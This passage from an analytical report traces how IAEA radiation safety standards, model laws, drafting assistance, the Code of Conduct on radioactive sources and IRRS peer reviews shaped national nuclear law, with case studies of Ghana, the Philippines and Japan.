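Article 15 of the regulations goes beyond the earlier project agreements. Anyone who already holds a source when the regulations take effect must notify the authority within 90 days and, in most cases, apply for a licence in the same period. This applies both to a hospital that received its source from the IAEA and to a private clinic that bought its own.

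#### Two weaknesses of a copied text

One weakness of the regulations was that most of their rules set goals and left the method open, for example by requiring "adequate" monitoring of a workplace. Such rules are fairly easy to draft, and they apply to many uses of radiation. But TECDOC-1067 acknowledges that regulators and users need a lot of time and skill to work out what each rule means for each practice. A new inspector can much more easily check compliance with a detailed rule that specifies which instrument to use and when.

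The countries that could adopt the model most quickly would therefore have the most trouble applying it. TECDOC-1067 recommended adding detailed rules later for common or hazardous practices, such as industrial radiography, and using consultants to help write them. A country that enacted the model without adding these rules would have a law that closely matched the international standard but gave its inspectors little guidance.

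National regulations copied from the international standard also have to be amended when it changes, whereas the duty in the supplementary agreement keeps up with revisions automatically. TECDOC-1067 made amendment easier by keeping the law short and putting the numerical limits in annexes to the regulations, which a state can usually change without going back to parliament. Still, when the IAEA's *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (2014) replaced the 1996 edition, a state that had copied the older text needed to revise its own.

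### Laws in force by 1999

Barretto's 1999 article gives the share of participating states that had reached each stage:

| Region and number of states | Radiation law in effect | Regulations in effect | Regulatory authority in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (11) | 82% | 46% | 73% |
| Latin America (10) | 89% | 78% | 78% |
| West Asia (9) | 33% | 22% | 22% |
| East Asia (5) | 80% | 20% | 80% |
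| Africa (17) | 65% | 29% | 41% |

By these percentages, about 35 of the 52 states had a law, but only about 20 had regulations. Barretto wrote that about 70% had achieved at least the first milestone, which is close to the share with a law. But the milestone also included regulations and a regulatory authority, and far fewer states had those. The missing regulations matter because the sample law leaves dose limits to the regulations. The figures do not show how many of the laws were older than the project, or how many states would have legislated without it. Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, for example, were preparing to join the European Union at the time. The project probably sped up legislation in many states, since it supplied a draft and a timetable, but the table does not show by how much.

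### National rules as a condition for supplying sources

The agency eventually made the supply of radiation sources depend on a country's regulatory system. Mroz, Reber and colleagues report in *Why an Effective National Regulatory Infrastructure Is Essential* that a resolution of the Board of Governors allows the IAEA to supply a source only if the state has a functional regulatory infrastructure for radiation safety that is consistent with the standards. They all worked in the agency's unit for the control of radiation sources.

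This condition is much stronger than the safety clause in the supplementary agreement, because a state has to meet it before the source arrives and a promise to handle that one source safely is not enough. It gives a government that wants a cobalt-60 unit for its cancer hospital a direct reason to pass a radiation law and appoint a regulator.

Mroz and colleagues do not date the resolution, but their paper cites works from 2012, so the rule existed by the time they wrote, in 2012 or later. The conditions the agency described in 1999 were weaker. A state had to approve an action plan before work on it began, and TECDOC-1067 referred to an expectation that recipients would implement the standards. A government could meet the first condition by promising a law it had not yet passed.

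In 2004, the IAEA had no general ban on helping states that lacked a regulatory framework. In that year's report, it proposed to establish such a framework "in the medium term" in all countries receiving its assistance, so some recipients did not yet have one. The framework was to consist of radiation laws and regulations, an authority with legal powers, and a working system of notification, licensing, inspection and enforcement. A ban on all assistance would also have defeated its own purpose, because states without a law needed help to write one. A rule that withheld only radiation sources would have avoided this problem.

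It is also unclear how firmly the agency has applied the rule. Mroz and colleagues do not mention any refusals or exceptions. The rule's strictness depends largely on what counts as "functional", since a state may have a good law and a named regulator but no inspectors. The country profiles gave the agency information for judging such cases, but in 2004 it was still proposing a mechanism to make the best use of the profiles.

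The rule also covered only sources supplied through the IAEA. The Board's resolution did not prevent a hospital with enough money from buying a source directly from a manufacturer. The condition therefore gave the agency influence mainly over governments that depended on it for equipment.

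## Model laws and drafting help since 2000

In 1997 the IAEA's lawyers began to reorganise legislative assistance, which helps states assess, draft and revise their nuclear law. They were building this up as their own programme when the agency's radiation safety division published its sample law in 1999.

Carlton Stoiber, a former US government lawyer who co-wrote both IAEA handbooks on nuclear law, described the new programme in the IAEA's *Bulletin* in June 2003. The lawyers now aimed for a long-term relationship with each state. They worked with technical staff from the agency's safety and technical cooperation departments, and they supplemented their drafting help with workshops and reference books.

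Any member state can ask for this help, however small its nuclear activities, according to the IAEA's *Legislative assistance*. The programme covers nuclear safety, nuclear security, liability for nuclear damage, and safeguards, which check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A state that asks for help because it has joined a liability treaty may end up revising the act that also governs its radiation regulator. The safety standards can therefore influence a law whose sponsors mainly wanted something else.

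### From request to enactment

Officials need to know what their existing law lacks before they draft a new one. The IAEA runs regional workshops on the basic elements of nuclear law, and others on putting a law into practice. At the workshops on putting a law into practice, officials report on the state of their own legislation. They also hear how neighbouring countries have solved similar problems, which Stoiber saw as a way to encourage states to make their laws more alike.

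The state's own experts then write the first draft, which the government normally sends to Vienna in English or another working language. The IAEA's Office of Legal Affairs chooses a recognised expert in nuclear law, who reviews the draft and prepares detailed comments together with the office. The expert checks it in three ways:

- as a piece of legislation, for gaps, overlaps, contradictions and rules that nobody could enforce
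- against accepted international practice, which mainly means the IAEA safety standards
- against the treaties that the state has joined or might reasonably be expected to join

Suppose a draft lets the energy minister overturn any decision of the radiation regulator. The clause might pass the first check, since it could be clear and easy to enforce. It would fail the second because the safety standards require the regulator to make its decisions independently. If the state planned to join the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the clause could also fail the third check, because that treaty requires states to separate regulators from bodies that promote nuclear energy.

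After the written comments, the state can ask for a meeting, which typically lasts several days and takes place at the agency's headquarters. Both sides bring lawyers and technical experts. Stoiber explained that both are needed because a lawyer who knows nothing about radiation may borrow unsuitable rules from other areas of law, while a physicist working alone may write an act that conflicts with the rest of the legal system. The state may then revise the draft and send it for another review. IAEA staff can also travel to the capital to meet officials and, where appropriate, members of parliament.

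The state controls the drafting throughout. The IAEA comments and makes recommendations, but Stoiber described drafting as primarily the job of the state's representatives. The agency cannot require a parliament to accept a comment, pass the bill or vote by a certain date. In return for its help, it expects the state to involve both lawyers and technical experts, report on its progress and let the agency review its legislation from time to time. Stoiber mentioned no penalty for a state that fails to do so.

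Comments on a draft law are only advice, but a government still has reasons to take them seriously. Stoiber noted that suppliers and aid agencies might withhold technology from a country with weak legal controls, and that a law based on unusual standards could interfere with trade. The IAEA's own condition for supplying radiation sources later added to the pressure. A ministry can also learn from the comments what other countries and the IAEA are likely to look for.

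Ghana's nuclear act shows how slow this process can be. *A Review of Ghana's National Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Power* (Issahaku and Asumda, 2023) reports that the IAEA's Office of Legal Affairs helped Ghana develop its nuclear law and train professionals over two decades. Before the bill reached parliament, the Ghana Atomic Energy Commission held a round table in Accra. According to Ghana News Agency's *Draft Nuclear Regulatory Authority Bill discussions*, about 50 participants, including ministers, members of parliament, nuclear scientists and staff of the Attorney General's department, discussed the new regulator's powers, staff, structure and funding. The meeting was also meant to satisfy IAEA requirements for a legal infrastructure.

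Ghana's government introduced the bill on 17 June 2014 but withdrew it because of problems with the text, according to GhanaWeb's *Nuclear energy gets legal backing*. The Parliament of Ghana's *Nuclear Regulatory Authority Act, 2015* (2015) became law on 14 August 2015. Technical staff of the Atomic Energy Commission contributed to the bill. They knew the subject, but the commission promotes nuclear technology and runs the country's research reactor, so they were helping to write the law for their employer's regulator.

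#### How many states have had this help

Stoiber counted more than 50 states in Europe, Africa, Asia and Latin America that received drafting help in the five years before June 2003, roughly ten a year. By 2009 the programme had assisted more than 100 states. Between July 2024 and June 2025 the agency's lawyers sent written comments on draft laws to 13 states.

The first of these figures counts states over five years, the second is a running total, and the third covers only written comments in a single year. Still, they suggest that demand continued after most states had some kind of nuclear law. Countries that had regulated only hospitals and factories began to plan nuclear power plants, and others had to update old acts to match new treaties. The figures do not show how many drafts became law, or how many of the agency's comments governments accepted.

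### Two handbooks on nuclear law

The agency's lawyers at first decided against a model law. Stoiber reported that they tried to draft one but found that states' legal, technical, economic and political circumstances differed too much for it to be practical. He warned that a text that did not fit a country could create more problems than it solved, and that an act copied from another country might prove impossible to apply. The legal office's position was notable because the radiation safety division had published its sample law only four years earlier.

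The IAEA published the *Handbook on Nuclear Law* in 2003. It explains what a nuclear law should contain and leaves the wording to the state. The first part covers the legislative process, the regulator, and the regulator's main activities of licensing, inspection and enforcement. The other parts cover radiation protection, the safety of sources and installations, liability, safeguards, trade controls and physical protection. Drafters can use the handbook as a checklist that refers them to the relevant treaties and safety standards.

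The 2003 handbook served as a checklist, which left officials with the hardest part of the work, drafting the law. It could remind an official that the regulator needed independence, but the official still had to write a clause that a court could apply. Over the next six years, officials from many of the states receiving help told the IAEA they wanted model wording. More than sixty states without nuclear power had also become interested in adopting it, and many of their laws covered only other nuclear uses, such as medicine and farming.

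The second volume, with the model texts, came out in 2010, seven years after the IAEA had rejected a model law. The agency's *New Tool to Draft National Nuclear Laws* described it as the first collection of its kind and a practical aid for people without a detailed background in the subject. Each chapter briefly explains the issues and then gives model articles with blanks for the names of the state, the regulator and other bodies.

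In the volume's foreword, Yukiya Amano, then Director General of the IAEA, called the model texts "only a starting point". The volume contains no rules on promoting or developing nuclear energy, which depend on a country's economic system. It also has no model structure for the regulator, because effective regulators vary so much in management, staffing and funding. To show some options, it refers readers to a web page of national laws, but the IAEA does not endorse these laws. The agency chose them partly because they were recent, clear and available in English, so they may represent some legal traditions much better than others.

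#### Choices the texts leave to the state

A drafter has to decide early whether to write one comprehensive act or several separate ones. The IAEA prefers a single act, because safety, security and safeguards overlap and one text makes gaps and contradictions less likely. It accepts that a state with a slow parliament may find it easier to add a new act or amend an old one, and the chapters can be used separately for that purpose.

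Estonia recently faced this choice. It had a Radiation Act but no law for licensing a nuclear power plant when its parliament, the Riigikogu, voted in June 2024 to support preparations for nuclear power, including a new act on nuclear energy and safety. Unlike many states in the 1990s, which started from nothing, Estonia had already put European Union rules on radiation into national law. Its drafters therefore had to fit the new act for reactors into a system that already regulated hospitals, industry and radioactive waste.

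Drafters also have to decide which rules go in the act and which go in the regulations. Like the 1999 sample law, the 2010 volume favours a fairly general act and leaves technical rules to the regulator. Its chapter on radiation protection is only 5 pages long, while the chapter on liability is 13. A state that enacts the model provisions will therefore still need regulations for most of the detail in the Basic Safety Standards.

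A treaty can sometimes fill such a gap by itself. In some countries, the constitution makes treaties part of national law automatically, and courts can apply them directly if they are precise enough. In others, the legislature has to rewrite their provisions as national rules. Voluntary safety standards don't become law automatically, so the supply of trained drafters is important.

### Training the people who draft

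Since 2011 the IAEA has run the Nuclear Law Institute, a two-week course for lawyers and officials that covers all branches of nuclear law and includes practice in drafting. It trains individuals and does not review particular bills. Its effect on a country's law depends on whether the people it trains still work in the relevant ministry when the government decides to legislate, and a small legal department can lose the benefit if one person resigns.

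The IAEA has tried to get more people trained in nuclear law. After its first conference on the subject in April 2022, it set up a pilot programme with universities to give students and young professionals more opportunities to study it. A country might then have several people who could work on a nuclear bill, some of them outside government.

The School of Drafting Regulations covers the technical rules below the act. In workshops and online modules, offered in several languages, officials look for gaps in their country's regulations and learn to draft or revise them. The IAEA's *School of Drafting Regulations on Nuclear Safety and Security* lists standard programmes on radiation, nuclear installations, transport, waste and emergencies, each tied to particular standards. For example, the transport course uses the agency's transport regulations, and the emergency course concentrates on rules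 for the organisations that operate facilities.

A combined course on radiation safety and the security of radioactive material uses three safety standards and three security guidance documents. The standards are GSR Part 1 on the legal and regulatory framework, the Basic Safety Standards, and GSR Part 4 on safety assessment. In December 2023 the agency tested another course, on computer security, in Germany, and it recommends follow-up training for the inspectors who will check compliance.

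The school is a clear example of assistance spreading a standard. The technical cooperation programme and other assistance funds have paid for specific courses, where officials write national rules with the IAEA's standard in front of them. No treaty requires them to copy its wording, but an official who has to produce 50 pages of regulations and has spent the course comparing national rules with the Basic Safety Standards will probably find it easiest to stay close to the standard.

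Other donors also use the IAEA standards when they help countries draft regulations. In its report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the Republic of Ghana (2022) said that it based its draft regulations on these standards. It had help from the IAEA, the European Union, and American and Canadian regulators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an EU project both commented on its draft rules for choosing reactor sites. Ghana also credited an IAEA workshop in February 2018 with helping it choose a mixture of detailed rules and general goals. With so many advisers, it is hard to trace a particular provision to any one of them, but their shared use of the IAEA standards made conflicting advice less likely.

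### One provision from standard to statute: the regulator's independence

The IAEA's requirements for a national legal framework have included an independent regulator since at least 2000. That year's standard, GS-R-1, called for a regulator effectively independent of bodies that promote nuclear technology or operate facilities. GSR Part 1 replaced it in 2010. Under Requirement 4 of the current edition, the government must ensure that the regulator is "effectively independent in its safety related decision making" and has "functional separation" from anyone whose interests or responsibilities could unduly influence its decisions.

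These words describe a result, and a parliament has to decide how to achieve it. In the 2010 volume, the IAEA explains that independence can never be absolute, because a regulator remains part of the government and has to hear legitimate interests. What matters is that it can set standards, issue licences, inspect and enforce without improper pressure. The volume suggests several ways to protect it:

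- separation from bodies with other functions
- fixed terms of office, and limits on removing officials for political reasons
- control over its own budget and staff
- reporting to someone without conflicting duties
- free access to the press and the public

The model articles turn most of this advice into legal text. They establish an "effectively independent authority" supervised by the president, the prime minister, the cabinet or a ministry that does not promote nuclear energy. The president or prime minister appoints its head for a fixed term, with approval from parliament or a similar body. The head can lose office only for "malfeasance, abuse of office or a criminal act". The regulator prepares its own budget, and the state must give it adequate money and staff.

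Parts of the model text are weaker than the advice. The articles that establish and fund the regulator do not mention the press. Another article puts the regulator's employees under the management of a "relevant governmental body", which the state has to name. A government could name a ministry, although the explanatory text recommends that the regulator control the employment of its own staff. The IAEA also admits that no clause can guarantee enough money, since parliament decides the budget every year. A right to adequate funding at least gives the regulator an argument in budget negotiations.

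Ghana and the Philippines both passed their acts after the model text appeared. The table compares the main points.

| | 2010 model text | Ghana's 2015 act and related rules | The Philippines' 2025 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | "Effectively independent authority" | Independent regulatory body | "Independent and quasi-judicial body" |
| Supervision | President, prime minister, cabinet or a non-promotional ministry | Ministry for environment, science and technology, which also promotes nuclear technology | The sections creating the regulator name no ministry |
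| Choice of the head | President or prime minister, with the approval of parliament or a similar body | President, with advice from the regulator's board and the Public Services Commission | President |
| Security of office | Fixed term; removal only for serious misconduct | Board members' terms end when a new government is formed | Five-year renewable term; removal only for just cause |
| Power to issue regulations | Regulator | Minister, on the board's advice, through parliament | Regulator |

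#### Ghana

Ghana's act gives its regulator many of the functions in the model text. It can issue, change, suspend and revoke licences, and it must keep a national register of radiation sources and of the people authorised to use them. The model has two separate registers, which Ghana combined in one provision. Ghana also added functions that suited its economy, such as regulating radioactive material in oil and gas production and mining, and a duty to make polluters pay for nuclear waste.

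These similarities do not prove that Ghana's drafters worked from the 2010 volume. Any radiation regulator needs a licensing power and a register, and the agency's 1999 sample law gives its regulator similar powers. The differences from the model are more informative, because there the drafters had to make a choice or follow an existing Ghanaian rule.

After a peer review in late 2024, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Ghana* (2024) found that the act establishes an independent regulator but that several rules hinder its independence in practice. The regulator reports to the environment and science ministry. That ministry is separate from the main promoter of Ghana's nuclear power programme, but it also supervises the organisation that runs the research reactor the regulator inspects.

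The act also allows anyone aggrieved by a decision by the regulator to complain to the minister, who must set up a panel to review it. The minister can accept or reject the panel's advice and then decide in the national interest. If the regulator shuts down a radiation source at a research institute because its shielding is poor, the institute can complain to the minister who supervises it, who can reopen the source. The mission recommended that the government protect the regulator's decisions from undue influence.

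The problem was that the final decision on appeal belonged to a politician with other responsibilities for nuclear technology. Appeals themselves were not the problem, since the 2010 volume has its own model provisions on them.

Another problem came from Ghana's Presidential (Transition) Act, which ends the terms of board members appointed by the president or ministers whenever a new government is formed. The regulator had had three boards since the nuclear act came into force, with long gaps between them. Even if the nuclear act had copied the model's fixed terms word for word, the two acts would have conflicted. The IAEA had warned drafters about this kind of problem in the 2010 volume and advised them to mention another law expressly if it was unclear whether that law applied to the regulator.

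The regulator has also drawn some of its leaders from the Atomic Energy Commission, which promotes nuclear technology. The first board included the director of the commission's radiation protection institute and a former head of the commission, according to Ghana Business News' *Ghana Nuclear Regulatory Authority Board inaugurated*. President John Mahama later appointed one of the commission's chief research scientists as acting head of the regulator, MyJoyOnline reported. Such overlap is probably hard to avoid soon after a statute separates the two bodies, in a country where most nuclear experts have trained or worked at one institution.

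The difference from the model law that may have had the largest effect is who can issue regulations. The model text gives this power to the regulator. In Ghana the minister makes regulations on the board's advice, and a draft also has to pass through the Attorney General's office and parliament. By 2022 the regulator had drafted 15 sets of regulations and was working on 7 more. Oppong-Ansah (2026), in *Nuclear regulatory gap threatens Ghana programme*, reported that parliament had passed none in nearly a decade. As a result, the technical content of the standards remained in draft, and the regulator relied on the act and on conditions in individual licences. Requiring parliament's approval does have a democratic justification, because it lets elected members decide on rules that can close a business.

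#### The Philippines

The Philippines passed its act ten years after Ghana. Energy Secretary Sharon Garin described it as consistent with "the latest" IAEA standards, according to the Daily Tribune's *PHL sets watchdog for nuclear safety* (2025). The country's nuclear research institute, PNRI, made a similar claim in *Congress passes the PhilATOM Bill*. PhilATOM, the new regulator, takes over the nuclear and radiation functions of all other government bodies.

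Much of the wording of the Congress of the Philippines' *Republic Act No. 12305* is close to the 2010 model. The regulator must "inspect, monitor and assess" facilities to verify compliance with the act, the regulations and the terms of licences. The model text uses the same three verbs and almost the same list of requirements. The provisions on cooperating with IAEA safeguards inspectors are also nearly identical, and both include the phrase "carrying out complementary access".

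The act's definition of registration, the simpler alternative to a licence, is a clearer sign of copying. It matches the model text word for word except for the regulator's name. It refers to the "legal person" responsible for a practice, while the rest of the act uses the Philippine term "natural or juridical person", so the drafters evidently copied the international definition without changing that term. They may have taken it from an IAEA glossary or an older standard, which use much the same wording, rather than from the handbook.

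Some borrowed terms are also older than the standards Garin had in mind. The act defines "intervention", a central category in the 1996 Basic Safety Standards, which the 2014 edition replaced. But its definition of a dose limit refers to a "planned exposure situation", a term from the newer edition. The mixture is unlikely to harm anyone, but it shows that a new law can combine terms from several generations of IAEA texts.

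The sections on independence follow the model much less closely. They keep the model's fixed term, at five years, but allow the president to reappoint the head any number of times. They do not require the approval of Congress, and they replace the model's short list of grounds for removal with "just cause as specified by law". Repeated reappointment could weaken independence, because a head who hopes for another term may be reluctant to annoy the president. The act partly offsets this by staggering the terms of the four deputies. The first four serve five, four, three and two years, which makes it harder for one president to replace the whole leadership at once.

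Congress also added protections that the model articles on the regulator's establishment do not contain. The head and deputies must have at least seven years of distinguished experience in a relevant field, and neither they nor their relatives up to the fourth degree may have any interest in a regulated company. As a quasi-judicial body, PhilATOM can hold hearings and order witnesses to appear, and its council decides by majority vote. These provisions reflect how the Philippines organises its regulators, and no IAEA text would have supplied all of them.

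The bill's wording doesn't show whether IAEA lawyers worked on it. The model texts have been free to read online since 2010, so a legislative assistant in Manila could have used them without contacting the agency. Published templates can therefore spread a standard without an assistance project.

### Do templates ignore local legal traditions?

Critics can object that a standard text brings one idea of government to countries with very different ones. An independent agency with its own budget and protected leaders may suit a state with a long history of such bodies, but it may look foreign where ministers answer personally for every public decision, and officials there may work around it. In 2003 the IAEA's own lawyers accepted much of this argument and gave it as their reason for having no model law.

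In the 2010 volume, the IAEA tells drafters to adapt the texts. It says there can be no "one size fits all" approach, and that the law must fit the country's legal system and the size of its nuclear programme. But it adds that states would benefit greatly from making their laws as similar as possible, because radiation risks and nuclear trade cross borders. The more a drafter changes a text to fit local conditions, the less similar the law will be to those of other states. The IAEA tries to balance the two aims but gives no general test for deciding when a local change has gone too far.

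The IAEA wrote the model provisions largely for drafters without much background in nuclear technology or nuclear law. These drafters will find a ready-made article most useful, but they will also have the most difficulty following the advice to adapt it, because they will struggle to judge the effect of a change. The review process offers some protection, since an outside expert reads the adapted text and can point out that a small change has removed something important. A government that only downloads the volume does not get this review.

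Both the Philippines and Ghana adapted the IAEA's model, so neither act supports the simplest version of the objection, that poor or inexperienced states copy what the agency sends them. Philippine legislators kept much of the technical vocabulary but redesigned the regulator in their own style. Some of Ghana's local rules, especially the minister's power over appeals, conflict with the safety standards. Good adaptation therefore requires knowledge of both the model and the country's other laws. An IAEA reviewer who reads only the nuclear bill may never learn that a separate act on presidential transitions will remove the regulator's board after the next election.

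## Codes of conduct and peer reviews since 2003

Governments that wanted neither equipment nor drafting help from the IAEA, including those of many rich countries, had little reason to worry about the terms attached to its assistance. Since 2003 the agency has put more effort into two methods that also reach these countries and add no legal duties. It asks governments to promise to work towards a code of conduct on radioactive sources, and it sends foreign regulators to compare a country's rules and practice with the safety standards.

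### The Code of Conduct on radioactive sources

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources on 8 September 2003. The General Conference welcomed the decision but recorded that the Code is not legally binding. The agency ranks sources in five categories by the harm they could do, and the Code covers the three most dangerous. A 2,000-curie cobalt-60 source for treating cancer falls in the top category. The Code applies whether a hospital received the source from the agency or bought it from a manufacturer, so it applies much more widely than the safety clause in assistance agreements.

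Poor countries as well as rich ones took an interest in the Code. According to the IAEA's drafting history, a conference of regulators in Buenos Aires called on states in December 2000 to apply an earlier version. In April 2001 a workshop on radiation law in Addis Ababa asked the agency to create a forum where African countries could consider it. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, governments worried more about terrorists using radioactive material, and the 2003 text placed more emphasis on theft and sabotage.

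Under the Code, every state should have laws and regulations that assign responsibilities within the government, provide for effective control of sources, and set requirements for radiation protection, safety and security. The law should create a regulator that can license, inspect and enforce, and that decides independently of anyone who promotes or manages sources. The state should also keep a national register of at least the sources in the top two categories.

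A government that had read the Basic Safety Standards or the 1999 sample law would have found little new in this. Tonhauser, the IAEA lawyer, explained that the agency's codes draw on its technical standards. The new element was that governments would endorse the content.

Under the Code, a government should also satisfy itself, as far as practicable, before allowing the export of a source in the top two categories, that the importing state has authorised the buyer and has the staff, resources and regulatory system to control the source. The agency's own rule on supplying sources does not affect a hospital that buys directly from a manufacturer, and the Code partly fills this gap. If the manufacturer's government follows the Code, the hospital may have trouble buying a source until its country has a working regulator. But the Code does not legally bind the exporting government either.

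#### Commitment by letter

A government makes a political commitment to the Code by writing to the IAEA's Director General. In 2003 the General Conference asked states to write that they supported the agency's efforts and were working towards following the Code's guidance. A minister can usually send this letter without a vote in parliament, and the letter sets no deadline. Even a state with no radiation law could honestly say it was working towards one.

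By early 2009, 94 states had made the commitment. The IAEA reports that the number had reached 137 by a review meeting in May 2019. Its list, updated in August 2025, has 153 states, or about 86% of IAEA members. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* urges the rest to do the same.

States have been slower to accept some of the guidance that supplements the Code. The agency approved guidance on imports and exports in 2004, and on disused sources in 2017. Only 75 countries had committed to the guidance on disused sources when the IAEA reported that Ghana had joined. One reason is that this guidance is much newer. Another may be cost, since a state that follows it has to arrange and pay for the storage, return or disposal of old sources.

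States also meet to discuss how they are carrying out the Code. More than 190 experts from 103 countries attended the 2019 meeting, and more than 270 from 128 countries attended in 2023. The IAEA (2023) reported that Rafael Grossi, its Director General, spoke of "steady progress" at the 2023 meeting but called for greater political commitment. These meetings give officials a reason to prepare an account of their own system, but attendance is voluntary.

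A commitment to follow the Code can lead to legislation, as in Luxembourg, which put the Code's provisions into its regulations in 2006. Change took longer in the Philippines. *Expanding Access to Peaceful Uses*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research organisation, reports on a talk by Maria Teresa Salabit about how the country had benefited from its commitment. More than 140 states had made the commitment by then. But the Philippines' nuclear research institute still both promoted and regulated nuclear technology, and Congress did not separate the two roles, as the Code recommends, until 2025, when it gave regulation to another body.

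### Is the Code more successful than a treaty?

Tonhauser (2009) used the Code to argue that states sometimes take up non-binding instruments more successfully than treaties. He compared the 94 commitments to the Code with the 10 states that had joined the binding Convention on Nuclear Safety in the same period. The table adds the latest totals, including the convention's 96 parties, as reported in the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025).

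| | Code of Conduct | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the text | 2003 | 1994 |
| Subject | The more dangerous radioactive sources | Civil nuclear power plants on land |
| How a state joins | Letter to the Director General | Formal consent to a treaty |
| States joining from 2003 to early 2009 | 94 | 10 |
| Total in mid-2025 | 153 | 96 |

The comparison understates how widely the convention had been adopted. Tonhauser counted every commitment to the Code, which was new, but counted only the parties that joined the nine-year-old convention after the Board approved the Code. His figure therefore leaves out more than 50 parties that had joined earlier.

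The two instruments also concern very different numbers of countries. Only about 30 countries have nuclear power plants, and nearly all of them had joined the convention by 2009. Countries without plants can join too, as Liberia did in the year to June 2025, but they have less reason to. By contrast, almost every country has hospitals or companies that use radioactive sources.

Joining a treaty also takes more work. A government often needs its parliament's approval, and parties to the convention must then report regularly on their nuclear safety and answer questions from the other parties. A letter about the Code carries no such duties, which explains some of the difference in numbers.

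Tonhauser's second example was the 47 states that had joined the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty against nuclear theft. If he meant new parties since 2003, as his wording suggests, the example partly counts against his argument, because 47 new parties in about six years is a good result for a treaty that dates from 1979.

The Code still spread faster. It gained 94 commitments in less than six years, while the convention gained about 50 parties in its first five years. Since 2009, another 59 states have committed to the Code and roughly 30 have joined the convention. These figures support the claim that governments are quicker to make a political promise about radioactive sources than a legal one about power plants, which is narrower than Tonhauser's claim.

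Tonhauser also described the implementation of non-binding instruments as successful, but the number of letters is not enough to test this. A test would require figures on how many of these states passed a law, built a register or started checking exports after they wrote to the IAEA.

It would be fairer to compare the Code with a treaty on radioactive sources, but states have never agreed on one specifically about the everyday control of these sources. The Code may have succeeded partly because there was no binding alternative. Non-binding codes can also fail to win agreement. IAEA members failed to agree on a planned code about ports, airports and carriers that refuse lawful shipments of radioactive material, according to World Nuclear News' *Multinational effort to tackle denial and delay of shipments of radioactive material*. Supporters turned instead to a joint statement that each country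 could choose to sign.

### How a peer review works

The IAEA's main review for regulators is the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). The agency created it in 2006 to replace several overlapping services, and had carried out 149 missions by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *IRRS home*. A lawyer commenting on a draft act sees mainly the text, whereas an IRRS team also interviews officials, reads internal documents and watches inspectors at work.

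A government normally requests a mission two to three years in advance, although the agency sometimes suggests one. The country's officials then carry out a self-assessment, in which they answer questions based on the safety standards, attach documents as evidence, compare their answers with the requirements and write an action plan. This usually takes more than nine months. A regulator may therefore find that the law does not give it a required power, and plan to ask for it, well before the foreign reviewers arrive.

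The team usually has 12 to 21 members, most of them experienced regulators from other countries, and stays for 9 to 15 days. It records its conclusions in three forms:

- recommendations, where something falls short of the Safety Requirements
- suggestions, where following the Safety Guides more closely could improve the system
- good practices, where the country does something better than most others

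Suppose a law allows inspectors to enter a factory only by appointment. Under the Requirements, inspectors shall have access at any time, so the team would make a recommendation that quotes the relevant paragraph and states whether the government or the regulator should act. The Requirements would remain voluntary, but the government would then have a document that identifies a specific fault in its law.

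The state keeps a good deal of control over the review. It can leave out some facilities or agencies if it gives reasons, and correct factual errors in the draft report. It also decides whether to publish the final version, although the IAEA encourages publication. The IAEA suggests a follow-up mission two to four years later, which the state also has to request.

### Japan: from a finding to a new law

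Japan had its first IRRS mission in June 2007, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007). Its regulator then belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the next mission, said the 2007 team had raised a problem with inspections but that Japan never acted on it, according to phys.org's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016).

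After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in 2011, Japan created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). Another IRRS team visited in January 2016. According to the IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016), the team found that the NRA had shown independence and transparency, but it also found serious weaknesses in inspections.

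Laws and binding ordinances specified the content and frequency of most inspections in detail. Inspectors had free access to a plant only during legally prescribed periods and otherwise needed the operator's agreement. The NRA made no unannounced inspections. At fuel facilities, its staff inspected all primary welding and checked the welders' qualifications. The reviewers feared that such duplication could weaken the operator's own responsibility for safety.

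The team compared this system with GSR Part 1, the IAEA standard on legal and regulatory frameworks, which requires both announced and unannounced inspections, and free access at any time. It recommended that the government simplify the inspection rules, give inspectors a formal right of access, and let officials at the lowest possible level decide when to inspect in response to events. The NRA could not do all this alone because some of the obstacles were in the law.

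Japan received the report, which made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions, in April 2016. Within about a week, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) announced that it would revise the law, nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to the United States for training, according to The Jakarta Post's *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review* (2016). In its annual report, the NRA listed drafting bills among its responses to the mission.

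The NRA then set up a study team of its commissioners, officials and outside experts. The team built the new system on the Reactor Oversight Process, which the United States uses to inspect nuclear power plants, and also drew on the IAEA standards and other regulators' practice. Parliament passed the revised Reactor Regulation Act on 7 April 2017, less than a year after the report arrived. The act gave inspectors free access to all facilities at any time and made it possible to replace the old checklists.

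The IAEA standard showed what was wrong with the old law but did not contain a complete inspection system that Japan could copy, so much of the practical detail came from the United States.

In January 2020 a team of 12 foreign regulators and 6 IAEA staff returned to check progress. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan* (2020) shows that the team closed 10 of the 13 recommendations and 12 of the 13 suggestions. It closed the item on inspections even though the new inspection system was still on trial and would not fully replace the old system until April. The team cited the progress made and "confidence in effective completion".

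A related recommendation shows that a country can satisfy reviewers without matching every word of a standard. GSR Part 1 requires on-site inspectors to have the power to order corrective action when a serious event is imminent. Japanese inspectors lacked this power in 2016. The reviewers quoted the requirement but asked only for a written enforcement policy and a faster way to issue urgent orders. By 2020, inspectors still could not order a reactor to shut down, but they could alert headquarters, where at least three commissioners always had to be available to act. The team accepted that this could produce a decision within minutes and closed the recommendation.

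The IAEA (2020) nevertheless said that putting the new inspections into practice was one of Japan's remaining challenges. At Japan's request, the team also reviewed the transport of radioactive material. It made four new recommendations on transport and one on protecting workers from radiation.

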